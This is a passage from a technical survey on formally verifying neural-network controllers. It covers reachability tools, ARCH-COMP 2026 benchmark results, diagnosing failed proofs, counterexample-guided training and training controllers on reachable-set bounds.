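NNV's results show the effect of omitting such links. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) ran NNV on a rover with three state variables and errors in its position readings, following NNV's documented practice of enclosing the set in a box after every step. They compared its set of dangerous starting states with the one from a Hamilton–Jacobi method, which divides the state space into a grid and computes at each grid point how close the worst case comes to the obstacle. NNV's set was 1.9 times as large for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about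 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took under half a minute on a GPU.

The grid method does not scale to large systems. Lin and colleagues used a million grid points for three state variables, and the same resolution for a drone with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴ points. The solver also introduces numerical error and, unlike a Taylor model, does not enclose that error in an interval.

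### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. In 2026 CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach entered the category for neural-network controllers, and the organisers ran all four on the same 64-core server. POLAR and DiffReach did not take part. The table gives the time in seconds each tool took to complete a proof over the full start set. It leaves out immrax, which does not model the hold and so solved a different problem.

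| Problem | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Cart on a spring, sigmoid controller | 4 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 |
| Cart on a spring, tanh controller | 4 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.12 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | Not proved | 67.3 | 824.7 |
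| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | Not proved |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 411.6 | 134.9 | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |

CROWN-Reach proved all 11, often by splitting the start set. It divided the quadrotor's start set into 1,024 pieces, which accounts for most of the 58 minutes it took. CORA proved the same requirement in 33 seconds with no reported splitting, while JuliaReach could prove it only for starting ranges 100 times narrower. In 2021, POLAR took 21 minutes on a laptop-class processor for a quadrotor controller of the same size over the same number of steps.

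The times somewhat understate the effort that all the tools require, because they exclude the work the developers did to choose settings for each problem and, in several cases, to pick a grid of pieces by hand.

Immrax proved the cruise-control problem in 0.12 seconds and the sigmoid and tanh versions of the cart in 0.04 seconds each. It proved the robust navigation controller safe in 33 seconds, after splitting the start set into 225 pieces. The report has conflicting results for attitude control, with a violation in immrax's results table and a proof in the text.

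CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found violations for an airplane controller and for a second double-pendulum controller within seven seconds. They also checked a discrete-time aircraft collision-avoidance system, reaching each verdict in less than half a second. That system's requirement covers every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools checked only fixed strategies, such as always taking the middle value, so their proofs cover only part of the requirement.

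Two problems remain open. One is balancing a pole on a cart with a controller that updates its command 500 times in ten seconds. CORA proved it only after cutting each starting range to 40 percent of its length. The other is a spacecraft docking problem in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement, but loose sets also contribute, since CORA's set grows uncontrollably over the 40-second horizon even though the simulations look stable. JuliaReach proved the requirement after halving the range of starting velocities.

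Results barely changed from 2025, apart from large speed-ups in JuliaReach. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so the difficulty comes mainly from the repeated interaction between the network and the plant.

The two navigation problems have the same robot, obstacle, goal and network size, and differ only in how the controller was trained. The standard controller was trained on individual states and the robust one on whole sets of states. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, and CROWN-Reach verified it six times faster. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller.

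## Finding out why a trained controller fails the check

A verifier can fail to prove a controller safe for three reasons: the controller violates the requirement, the bound is too loose, or the verifier ran out of time before its bounds became tight enough. Three tests usually distinguish these cases, and running them first can avoid days spent retraining a safe controller because of a loose bound.

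### Searching for a real violation

The test that takes the least compute is to run projected gradient descent, the search α,β-CROWN starts with, over the whole horizon. The engineer defines a margin, such as the smallest distance between the state and the unsafe set at any step, and each update changes the starting state to reduce that margin.

In the scalar loop with k = 2.3, the next state is −1.3x, and states beyond ±1.2 are unsafe. A start at 0.4 has a margin of 0.68. With a step size of 0.2, each update moves the start by 0.26, first to 0.66 and then to 0.92, where the margin is only 0.004. The third update reaches 1.18, which is outside the start set, so the projection moves it back to 1. The next state is then −1.3, which is unsafe.

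Once an ordinary simulation confirms the violation, further verification is pointless. The engineer can add the simulation's starting state to the training data and retrain, but should first check whether any controller could succeed from that state. For example, if a pendulum's motor is too weak to stop a fast swing, the engineer has to remove the states that lead to such swings from the set of starting states.

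A search that finds no violation is only weak evidence that none exists. Outside a narrow spike in the scalar controller's output, the gradient points toward the ends of [−1, 1], so the search misses the spike unless it starts inside it. Searching the verifier's undecided boxes is more likely to find a violation, because any that remain must be in one of those boxes.

### Measuring the looseness

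The next test compares the bound with the spread of many simulated runs. The runs all stay inside the true reachable set, so the gap between their spread and the bound is at least as large as the bound's looseness.

Suppose the bound reaches 1.3 and the unsafe set begins at 1.2. If the simulated runs reach only 0.5, the bound is probably loose, and a tighter method is worth trying. If they reach 1.19, the bound is loose by at most 0.11, and the controller comes within 0.01 of the unsafe set. Retraining it for a larger margin then makes more sense than refining the bound.

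Random runs can make a bound look looser than it is, especially with many state variables. With six variables, a random start has a one-in-a-million chance of lying in the tenth of every range nearest a given corner. A gradient search that pushes each state variable to its extremes gives a better estimate of how loose the bound is.

Repeating the comparison at every step helps locate the problem. If the ratio of the two widths grows steadily, the likely cause is the wrapping effect or bounds that ignore how the command depends on the state, and bounding several steps together may help. A sudden jump in the ratio suggests that the set has become too wide for the relaxations at that step, so splitting the set there may help more.

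The third test is to split the start set further and see whether the bound keeps shrinking. The table shows the bound that interval arithmetic gives on the next state's distance from zero for three versions of the scalar controller.

| Pieces | k = 0.5 | k = 2.15 | k = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.15 | 3.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.15 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.65 | 1.80 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 1.28 | 1.43 |
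| 64 | 0.52 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| True value | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.30 |

With k = 0.5, two pieces are enough to prove that the state stays below 1.2. With k = 2.3, the bound levels off at 1.3, so more splitting will not bring it below 1.2. In this example, each doubling of the number of pieces halves the remaining error, so the limit is approximately the latest bound minus the latest drop. For k = 2.3, going from two pieces to four lowers the bound by 0.5 to 1.8, which gives an estimate of 1.3. The estimate indicates whether a longer run is worthwhile, but it is not a proof.

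The controller with k = 2.15 is safe, but its margin is only 0.05, so the proof takes more than 40 pieces. If six state variables each needed 41 pieces, the verifier would have to process almost five billion boxes and could run out of time even though the controller is safe. More computing time is the right remedy if the estimated number of boxes is small enough to process. Otherwise the engineer needs a tighter method or a controller with a larger margin.

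### Training on counterexamples

The older remedy for a failed check is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which alternates between finding states that violate the requirement and training the controller on them. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which a mixed-integer solver either certifies the controller or returns counterexamples for the next round. Every round takes a lot of computation because it runs this solver.

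Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, replaced the solver with projected gradient descent during training and ran the verifier only afterwards. They train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, which should fall at every step. The aim is to prove that the system converges to its resting point from every state in a box B where V is below a threshold ρ. These states form part of the region of attraction, the set of all starts from which the system converges. A state x in B, followed by x⁺, passes if either condition holds:

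- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the guarantee does not cover x;
- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x⁺ is still in B.

The constant κ sets how fast V must fall. Let H(x⁺) measure how far x⁺ lies outside B, and let c be a positive weight. The violation at x is then

max(0, min(max(0, V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + c·H(x⁺), ρ − V(x))),

which is positive only if both conditions fail. Each training round has three steps:

1. Search the boundary of B for the smallest value of V, and set ρ to a fixed multiple of it.
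2. Run projected gradient descent from many random states to maximise the violation, and store the states it finds.
3. Adjust the networks to reduce the violation at all stored states. Further loss terms enlarge the region where V < ρ and keep the weights small, which makes verification easier.

Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in B, including states that the final guarantee would not cover. For a drone with six state variables moving in a vertical plane, Yang and colleagues found that the search always found violations of this requirement. Under their weaker condition, they trained a controller that α,β-CROWN could verify. Persistent counterexamples can therefore come from a requirement that is too strict rather than from a bad controller.

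They also produced the first formal stability guarantees for neural controllers that receive only sensor readings and must estimate the full state. Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum with a fully known state, 1.1 hours for the six-variable drone and 8.9 hours for a drone that measures distances with a laser sensor. The last problem has eight variables, including the errors in the state estimate, although its controller has only two hidden layers of eight neurons each.

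In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the released training code, which took 7 to 12 minutes per system. For the laser-equipped drone, training took 7.5 minutes and verification took about 70 times as long. They attribute the slow verification to the training objective, because removing violations at individual states does not tighten the bounds over the regions between them.

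Any loss computed from sampled states is identical for the one-neuron and two-neuron versions of the scalar controller, so training on it does not favour the version that is easier to bound unless a separate term penalises the weights. For the same reason, training can produce controllers that look safe in simulation but can be verified for only a few steps.

Training with a pointwise loss can also stop too early. If training starts at k = 2.3 and penalises only states beyond 1.2, the loss reaches zero at k = 2.2, where the worst next state is exactly 1.2. The controller then has no margin, so interval arithmetic would need infinitely many pieces to verify it. Adding a margin of 0.1 to the loss moves k to 2.1, and about 20 pieces are then enough.

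CEGIS works with any verifier, including one that is not differentiable, because its search needs only gradients of the plant and the networks. It also gives useful gradients when the bounds are too loose to provide them. For example, in the scalar loop with k between 0 and 1, minimising the interval bound switches the controller off, while training on the worst simulated state correctly increases k. Methods that train on bounds often keep a counterexample term for this reason.

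Researchers still use CEGIS with a solver in the outer loop. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, search for violations by gradient descent every ten training epochs, then call a mixed-integer verifier. If verification fails, they add the states the verifier returns to the training data and train again. Training both networks from random weights often fails, so they first teach the controller to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller designed for the plant's behaviour near its resting point. Li and colleagues list this need for special starting weights as a drawback of CEGIS.

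### What makes a network hard to bound

The number of unstable ReLUs affects how hard a network is to verify more than the total number does. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) points out that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

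Training can change which neurons are unstable without changing the commands. Over the start set [−1, 1], the scalar controller −0.5x equals

u = 0.5 − 0.5·ReLU(x + 1).

The neuron's input lies in [0, 2], so it is always active and CROWN's bound is exact. In the original two-neuron version, both neurons switch at x = 0. The reachable set shrinks toward that point, so both remain unstable at every step.

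Large weights widen the computed ranges, which makes more neurons unstable. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier of handwritten digits that they had trained to resist small disturbances. With a limit of an hour per image, an exact verifier could prove only 19 percent of the first 100 test images robust, mostly because it ran out of time. After they penalised the sum of the absolute weights and removed very small weights, it proved 89 percent of the full test set robust with a limit of two minutes per image. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.17 to 98.99 percent.

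They then penalised instability by adding −tanh(1 + lu) to the loss for each neuron with input range [l, u]. This term is close to 1 for a neuron whose range extends far on both sides of zero and close to −1 for one that is clearly stable. The penalty made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. The later *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* instead encourages each neuron to stay in the same state across nearby inputs, which also reduces the number of unstable neurons and tightens the bounds.

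High sensitivity to the input also loosens bounds, but a controller needs some sensitivity to stabilise an unstable plant. If the plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the command −kx stabilises it only when k is between 0.2 and 2.2, so a network with sensitivity below 0.2 is easy to bound but leaves the loop unstable. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) therefore limits each controller's sensitivity to a value at or slightly above that of a linear quadratic regulator. The limits range from 3 for a unicycle to 84 for a pole balanced on a cart.

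### Training for verification

Lin, Ivanov and colleagues, in *T4V* (2022), proposed a general way to make these trade-offs explicit, which they call training for verification. The engineer identifies a property that helps the chosen verifier, writes a loss for it and minimises

λ·L_task + (1 − λ)·L_verify.

Lowering λ puts more emphasis on verifiability. The property to train for depends on the verifier. For tools that use interval arithmetic, the loss encourages the weights in each layer to share a sign by penalising negative weights nine times as heavily as positive ones.

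Lin and colleagues give an example with two inputs in [−0.01, 0.01] and two hidden values, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 3(x₁ + x₂). The output 5h₁ − 3h₂ equals −4(x₁ + x₂), so its true range is ±0.08. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the cancellation and gives ±0.28. If the output is 5h₁ + 3h₂ instead, nothing cancels, and the interval bound of ±0.28 is exact. They prove that interval bounds are exact for any chain of linear layers whose weights share a sign within each layer. The bounds are also exact with ReLUs between the layers, because ReLU never decreases, so all the neurons in a layer reach their extremes at the same two corners of the input box.

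They tested the method on image classifiers, counting how many of up to 200 images the verifier could settle within one or two minutes. For digit classifiers with two hidden layers, the share rose to as much as 90 percent. Small amounts of the extra loss made networks much easier to verify with little drop in accuracy, but larger amounts reduced accuracy, especially in a network with five hidden layers. Because a fragile network can be easy to settle by finding a counterexample, they also attacked 1,000 images with projected gradient descent. The extra loss improved resistance to these attacks when the original loss concerned only accuracy. On digit classifiers already trained with interval bounds, it still improved verifiability but somewhat reduced accuracy and robustness. Results for colour photographs were broadly similar but varied more between training runs.

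The same-sign rule works less well for controllers, because interval arithmetic still loses the cancellation between command and state regardless of the signs inside the network. Lin and colleagues left closed loops to future work and warned that verification is likely to fail if the controller is not robust, even when the network is easy to verify.

### Choosing a controller that can be checked

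Xiao and colleagues call this approach co-design, in which the engineer trains the network to be easy to verify rather than training it first and then looking for a verifier strong enough to handle it. This is possible because networks usually have more weights than the task requires, so many settings of the weights perform about equally well, and some are much easier to verify. The engineer can also simplify the weights after training, but *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* notes that the finished network limits how much this can help.

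Small weights, stable neurons and matching signs are only indirect measures of verifiability. Each can improve while the closed loop's reachable-set bound still intersects the unsafe set. If the verifier is differentiable, the training loss can include the reachable-set bound directly.

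## Writing a training loss on reachable sets

Researchers first put guaranteed bounds into a training loss to make image classifiers robust. A classifier scores every label and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose each pixel may change by up to ε, and let m be the smallest lead that the correct label can then have over any other label. If m is positive, no permitted change alters the answer. A gradient search for a bad image finds a lead that some permitted image produces, so its result is never smaller than m. A verifier computes a lower bound on m, and certified training adjusts the weights to raise that bound.

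In 2018 Wong and Kolter trained classifiers on bounds from linear relaxations, Raghunathan and colleagues used semidefinite relaxations, and Mirman and colleagues tried several shapes of set, including boxes. Gowal and colleagues then found that plain intervals, the loosest of these bounds, usually produced better classifiers than the tighter and slower methods. Their loss is

κ·ℓ(actual scores) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(worst-case scores),

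where ℓ is the ordinary training loss. The worst-case scores put the correct label at its lower bound and every other label at its upper bound. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0 and moves gradually towards the full requirement.

Training produced networks that the loose interval method could verify almost as well as an exact solver. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.3, the exact solver could not prove that the answer was robustly correct for 8.05 percent of the test images, and intervals alone failed on 8.21 percent. One pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and two minutes for a method based on linear relaxation.

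*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combined the two kinds of bound in a method called CROWN-IBP. The method uses intervals to compute the ranges inside the network and one backward CROWN pass to bound the final output. The loss contains a weighted average of the interval and CROWN bounds, which is a valid bound because both of them are. At ε = 0.3, this reduced the share of unproved digits from 8.55 percent, the best earlier result with intervals, to 7.02 percent.

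### Scoring a controller by its reachable set

A controller has no correct label, so its loss has to come from the safety requirement. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, scored a controller by two numbers computed from its reachable-set bound:

- The safety score is the distance from the bound to the unsafe set. If they overlap, it is minus the size of the overlap.
- The goal score is the size of the overlap between the bound and the goal. If they don't overlap, it is minus the distance between them.

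For example, if everything beyond ±1.2 is unsafe, the bound [−1, 1] has a safety score of 0.2. The bound [−1.3, 1.3] overlaps the unsafe set by 0.1 on each side, so its score is −0.2. The goal of training is to raise both scores. Wang and colleagues also tried a version based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far points spread evenly over one set would have to move to be spread evenly over another.

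The method uses existing verifiers for continuous motion, which do not supply gradients. It therefore estimates them by changing the weights by a small amount p in one direction and then in the opposite direction, running the verifier on both versions, and dividing the difference in score by 2p. This works with any verifier that returns a set.

A positive goal score shows that the bound touches the goal, but not that any run reaches it. After training, the method cuts the start set into pieces and keeps those whose whole bound lies inside the goal at some moment. The proof covers only those pieces.

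The published version, *Design-while-Verify* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), reports results for three systems. One is a cruise controller with two adjustable parameters. The other two use neural controllers. They are the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system with two state variables, and a system with three state variables. The totals below are the number of updates multiplied by the time per update.

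| System | Verifier | Updates | Time per update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Flow* | 62–64 | 6 s | 6 min |
| Oscillator | ReachNN | 9–11 | 516 s | 77–95 min |
| Oscillator | POLAR | 9–12 | 72 s | 11–14 min |
| Three variables | ReachNN | 6–7 | 195 s | 20–23 min |
| Three variables | POLAR | 18–42 | 23 s | 7–16 min |

The verifier proved all of these controllers safe and goal-reaching, although for the oscillator the proof with the distance-and-overlap scores covered only 60 percent of the start set. DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning method, took more than 13,000 updates on the oscillator, and the verifier could not determine whether the resulting controller was safe. The update counts are not comparable, because a DDPG update involves no verification. The start sets were also small, and the oscillator's was a square with sides of 0.02.

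Computing tighter bounds with ReachNN lengthened the oscillator's training from about 77 minutes to 91. The training needed about seven updates instead of nine, but each update took 780 seconds instead of 516.

Very loose bounds can stop training. In the 2021 version, Wang and colleagues tried to train a neural cruise controller over 75 steps. The car has to brake to avoid the vehicle in front and then accelerate towards the goal, so the controller must react strongly to small changes in the state. This made the bounds so loose that small changes to the weights did not alter the reachable set, so the estimated gradient was zero. They avoided this by using a network for the first six steps and a linear controller for the next 50.

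### Differentiating through the bounds

Because CROWN's bounds have gradients, automatic differentiation can replace the trial changes. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, used this to train controllers in discrete time. "Relaxed" here means fast and sound but incomplete. Their loss uses only the computed boxes, with no simulated runs and no reward from the environment. The method works as follows:

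1. Give the controller random weights and take the box of starting states.
2. Run CROWN on the plant and controller together to get a box for the next step. Repeat from that box until the end of the horizon.
3. Compute the loss from all the boxes.
4. Differentiate the loss with respect to every weight, and update the weights with Adam, a common form of gradient descent.
5. Check whether the boxes meet the requirement. If they don't, go back to step 2.

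Each weight affects every box directly, and it also affects each box after the first through the boxes before it. The gradient includes all these effects. One of their controllers has 1,170 weights. Estimating its gradient one weight at a time would take 2,340 verifier runs over the whole horizon for each update. Automatic differentiation takes only a few times as much computation as one run. Changing many weights at once would need fewer runs than changing them one at a time, but would give a noisier estimate.

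Training on the Van der Pol oscillator took 44.5 seconds, compared with 187.6 seconds for Chaudhury and colleagues' reproduction of the method with numerical gradients. The speedup should be greater for larger networks, but they timed only this small system.

For continuous motion, Shen and Chou differentiate through Taylor-model enclosures in a similar way. Their loss is an ordinary prediction or tracking loss plus a penalty on the size of the reachable set, whereas Chaudhury and colleagues build the whole loss from the boxes.

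### The terms of the loss

The loss is a weighted sum of several terms, each summed over the steps. In one example, the goal covers [6.5, 7.5] in both x and y. The box is [6.8, 7.6] × [6.2, 7.0] at one step and [6.9, 7.5] × [6.4, 7.0] at the next.

| Term | Quantity at each step | Value for the first box |
|---|---|---|
| Goal distance | Distance from the centre of the box to the centre of the goal | 0.45 |
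| Overlap | Product of the lengths that the box and a region share along each axis | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Volume | Product of the side lengths of the box | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Invariance | Distance between the upper corners of this box and the next, plus the same for the lower corners | 0.10 + 0.22 = 0.32 |

Training should increase overlap with the goal and reduce overlap with obstacles. Because training minimises the loss, the goal overlap needs a negative weight and the obstacle overlap a positive one. Chaudhury and colleagues' printed weights do not follow this rule consistently, so anyone reproducing the experiments should check the signs in the released code.

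No single term is enough. The overlap term has no gradient when the box and the region don't overlap, so it can't guide a distant box towards the goal. The goal-distance term can guide it, but depends only on the box's centre, so an enormous box centred on the goal scores as well as a small one. The volume term limits the size, but it multiplies the sides together, so a box 10 units long and 0.001 wide counts as small even though it could stretch across an obstacle.

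For the quadrotor, Chaudhury and colleagues replaced the obstacle overlap with a term based on distance. This term penalises the box when the point of the box nearest to the obstacle's centre comes within one unit of the obstacle's surface, so its gradient pushes the box away before the two touch. However, if the box grows until it contains the obstacle's centre, the nearest point is the centre, and the term no longer has a useful gradient. Other terms then have to shrink or move the box.

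All these terms are penalties, so the check in step 5 is still necessary. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) calls these methods "set-based training" and proposes an alternative, ReachECO, which uses a failed closed-loop check to find where the controller needs correcting, builds the corrections into the controller and verifies it again.

### Tests on a unicycle and a quadrotor

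The unicycle model has a position and a heading, and the controller sets its speed and turning rate. In the first test of Chaudhury and colleagues, the vehicle starts near (0, 1), with an uncertainty of 0.1 in each variable. It must reach a goal around (7, 7) without touching obstacles around (2, 4) and (8, 2). They compared three controllers:

- A network that they trained with numerical gradients was sensitive to the starting state and performed poorly.
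- An affine controller (a linear function plus a constant) that they trained on CROWN's boxes avoided the obstacles in simulation, but the boxes overlapped one of them.
- A network with 64 neurons that they trained on CROWN's boxes reached the goal in 24 steps, and its boxes missed both obstacles.

The affine controller has no neurons to relax, so the looseness in its bounds must come from the sines and products in the plant's dynamics and from enclosing each set in a box. The network probably did better because its greater flexibility let training find a path on which these errors were harmless. The comparison with numerical gradients was not quite even, because that method used a slightly different loss.

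In a second test, which isolated the volume term, Chaudhury and colleagues trained two unicycle controllers, with weights of 4 and 0.05 on that term. Simulated runs of the two look almost the same, but CROWN's boxes are much tighter for the controller with the larger weight. The paper shows this difference in plots but does not measure it. A more powerful verifier could presumably tighten the other controller's bounds, but it would take longer. The difference between the controllers matters most if a vehicle has to repeat the check while moving, for example when an obstacle appears.

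The quadrotor model has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. The controller sets the acceleration along each axis directly, so the model leaves out the tilting by which a real quadrotor accelerates sideways. The start set is large, covering a cube of positions with sides of 1 and velocities of up to 0.5 in either direction along each axis. After 3,000 updates, none of the boxes over 20 steps touched either of the two obstacles, and Chaudhury and colleagues did not have to split the start set. Simulated runs moved towards the goal, but the result proves only that the drone avoids the obstacles. The researchers suggest that this kind of training makes verifiers less dependent on splitting in general, but they left that question for future work.

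### Why one box inside another proves invariance

Another unicycle test used the invariance term from step 22 onwards. After 16,400 updates, the box for step 23 lay inside the box for step 22. Call these boxes B₂₃ and B₂₂, and let F(B₂₂) be the set of states that the loop reaches from B₂₂ in one step. CROWN computed B₂₃ from the whole of B₂₂, so

F(B₂₂) ⊆ B₂₃ ⊆ B₂₂.

B₂₂ is therefore an invariant set, and a proof over 22 steps extends to all later time steps.

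The argument depends on computing each box from the previous one. A verifier that bounds step 23 directly from the start set usually gets a tighter box, but that box covers only runs from the start set. B₂₂ also contains states that none of those runs visit at step 22, and the direct bound may not contain the states that follow them. So B₂₂ may not be invariant even if the direct bound lies inside it.

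The invariance term only makes successive boxes similar. It is zero when they are identical, and it penalises shrinking as well as growth. The proof comes from the separate check that one box contains the next.

The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because it allows the vehicle to remain more than three units from the goal for ever. The invariant box runs from 8.417 to 13.911 in x, a width of about 5.5, while the goal is 1 wide and centred on x = 12. In y the box is 1.01 wide, close to the width of the goal. A smaller invariant set would be more useful here, whereas for a stability guarantee the set should cover as many starting states as possible.

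### What the loss does to the scalar controller

With k free in the scalar loop, the loss can be the half-width of the bound after one step from [−1, 1]. The goal-distance term would not help here, because every box is centred on zero regardless of k. The true half-width is |1 − k|, which is smallest at k = 1.

| k | True | Intervals | CROWN, best slope | CROWN, start set split at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
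| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

As before, minimising the interval bound 1 + k lowers k to zero and switches the controller off.

To find CROWN's best bound, keep the slope α free as well:

x⁺ ≤ (1 − k/2 − αk)x + k/2.

For k up to 2/3, α = 1 makes this bound exact. For k between 2/3 and 2, the best slope cancels the coefficient of x and leaves k/2. Training therefore raises k to 2/3 and stops. A larger k would shrink the true set further, but the relaxation error would grow faster than the set shrinks. The resulting controller is good but not optimal, cutting the state to a third at every step.

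Splitting the start set at zero makes the bound exact for every k, so training reaches k = 1. Splitting can also make interval bounds work for training, given enough pieces. With equal pieces of width w and k between 0 and 1, the interval bound is 1 − (1 − w)k. One piece gives 1 + k, as before. Two pieces give 1 for every k, so the gradient is zero. Four pieces give 1 − 0.5k, and training raises k to 1.

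### How the network adapts to the verifier

The limit at k = 2/3 also disappears if training can change more of the network. Add the same constant b inside both neurons:

u = −k·ReLU(x + b) + k·ReLU(−x + b).

For b between 0 and 1, CROWN's bound is smallest at k = 2/(3 + b), where it equals (1 − b)/(3 + b). Raising b from 0 to 1 lowers this minimum from 1/3 to 0. At b = 1, both neurons are active for every state in the start set, and with k = 1/2 the command is exactly −x. Training has then produced a network that computes the best command in a form that CROWN bounds exactly.

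No change to the network has this effect on unsplit intervals. Their bound is as wide as the start set plus the range of commands, so only a constant command minimises its width. In an image classifier, all the looseness arises inside the network, where training can reduce it. Interval training can therefore work very well on images and still fail on a controller.

A loss on a bound rewards an improvement to the network only if it also improves the bound. Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers using interval bounds. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, intervals failed to verify 10.7 percent of the images, while CROWN, which is normally much tighter, failed to verify 65.3 percent. CROWN is never looser than intervals if all its lower slopes are zero, so the gap must come from its usual rule for choosing slopes. Gowal and colleagues point out that earlier studies had also produced networks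 that only the verifier used in training could handle well, so they compared methods with an exact solver.

The first verifier to try on a trained controller is therefore the one that supplied its training bounds. If another tool fails to verify the controller, it may still be safe.

Training on tighter bounds can have drawbacks too. When Zhang and colleagues trained a digit classifier with an earlier method based on linear relaxation, its weights stayed the same or shrank, and its verified error rose at large ε. They suspect that such training restricts the network too much. The CROWN loss has a similar effect in the scalar loop, where it holds k at 2/3.

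Li and colleagues suggest keeping a counterexample term alongside the bound, but the term needs enough weight to overcome the bound's gradient. In the scalar loop with k below 1, the worst simulated state gives a gradient of −1 with respect to k, and the unsplit interval bound gives +1. The counterexample loss therefore needs more than half of the total weight to move k towards 1. CROWN's bound has a gradient of only +1/2 when k is between 2/3 and 1, so the counterexample loss needs more than a third of the weight there.

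### Training on exact sets

One way to avoid the looseness is to compute the network's output set exactly. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) uses hybrid zonotopes to do this for ReLU networks. The size of the set's description grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

Their loss scales the input set. Let r* be the smallest scaling factor at which the output set touches the unsafe region. The loss is 1 − r*, and the original input set is safe if r* is greater than 1. In the scalar loop with k = 2.3, the start set [−r, r] leads to [−1.3r, 1.3r], which touches the unsafe region at 1.2 when r = 0.92. The loss is therefore 0.08, and training has to reduce it. With k = 2.15, r* is 1.04, so the loss is negative and the controller is safe.

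A mixed-integer program can find r* exactly, but its solution may not change when the weights change slightly, so its gradient can be zero or undefined. Chung and Kousik instead take an approximate gradient from a linear program, which lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. Every five updates, they use a mixed-integer solver to check whether the exact output set is safe.

They measured how long it took to move a network's output set for a square of inputs out of an unsafe square, and compared the result with a method that Chung, Kousik and others published in 2021.

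| Neurons in one hidden layer | New method | 2021 method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 s | 3.7 s |
| 20 | 0.11 s | 1,598 s |
| 30 | 0.11 s | Timed out |
| 120 | 11 s | Not reported |
| 240 | 48 s | Not reported |

With 240 neurons, each update took about 12 seconds. Computing the gradient took 98 percent of the training time because it involves inverting large matrices, which takes work that grows with the cube of the number of neurons. The exact check took 0.3 seconds.

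This growth makes long control loops difficult. The unicycle controller of Chaudhury and colleagues has 64 neurons, so chaining 24 steps into one function gives 1,536 neurons. If the cubic growth continued, each update would take about 50 minutes, and their training used 20,000 updates. The method would also need a separate way to bound the sines and products in the unicycle's dynamics.

Chung and Kousik avoided long chains in both of their control examples. In the first, a controller with three neurons had to make a chosen region invariant for a double integrator. Checking invariance takes only one step, and the exact sets allowed the region to be non-convex. Training succeeded after 625 updates, which took 12.6 seconds. However, training was very sensitive to the settings, and scaling the input set differently could leave it without useful gradients. The method also cannot determine whether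 any controller could make the region invariant. In this case, earlier work had shown that each of the region's two convex parts could be made invariant.

The second example was a car that parks by drifting. A small network predicted the car's position at any time during the manoeuvre, so there was no need to compute it step by step. Training found a safe plan after 80 updates and 13.7 seconds. Chung and Kousik estimated the network's error from samples, so the guarantee holds only if the samples captured the largest error.

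Training a controller to give one constant command in each grid cell also removes the network's looseness. As *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* explains, the verifier then never has to approximate the network. However, if the grid has the same resolution in every state variable, the number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables.

### Training from backward reachable sets

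*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) computes the sets before training the network. A standard planner first finds a safe path to the target. The method then works backward from the target, building a zonotope around each point of the path. All the zonotopes avoid the obstacles, and every state in one zonotope has a permitted command that leads into the next under any permitted noise.

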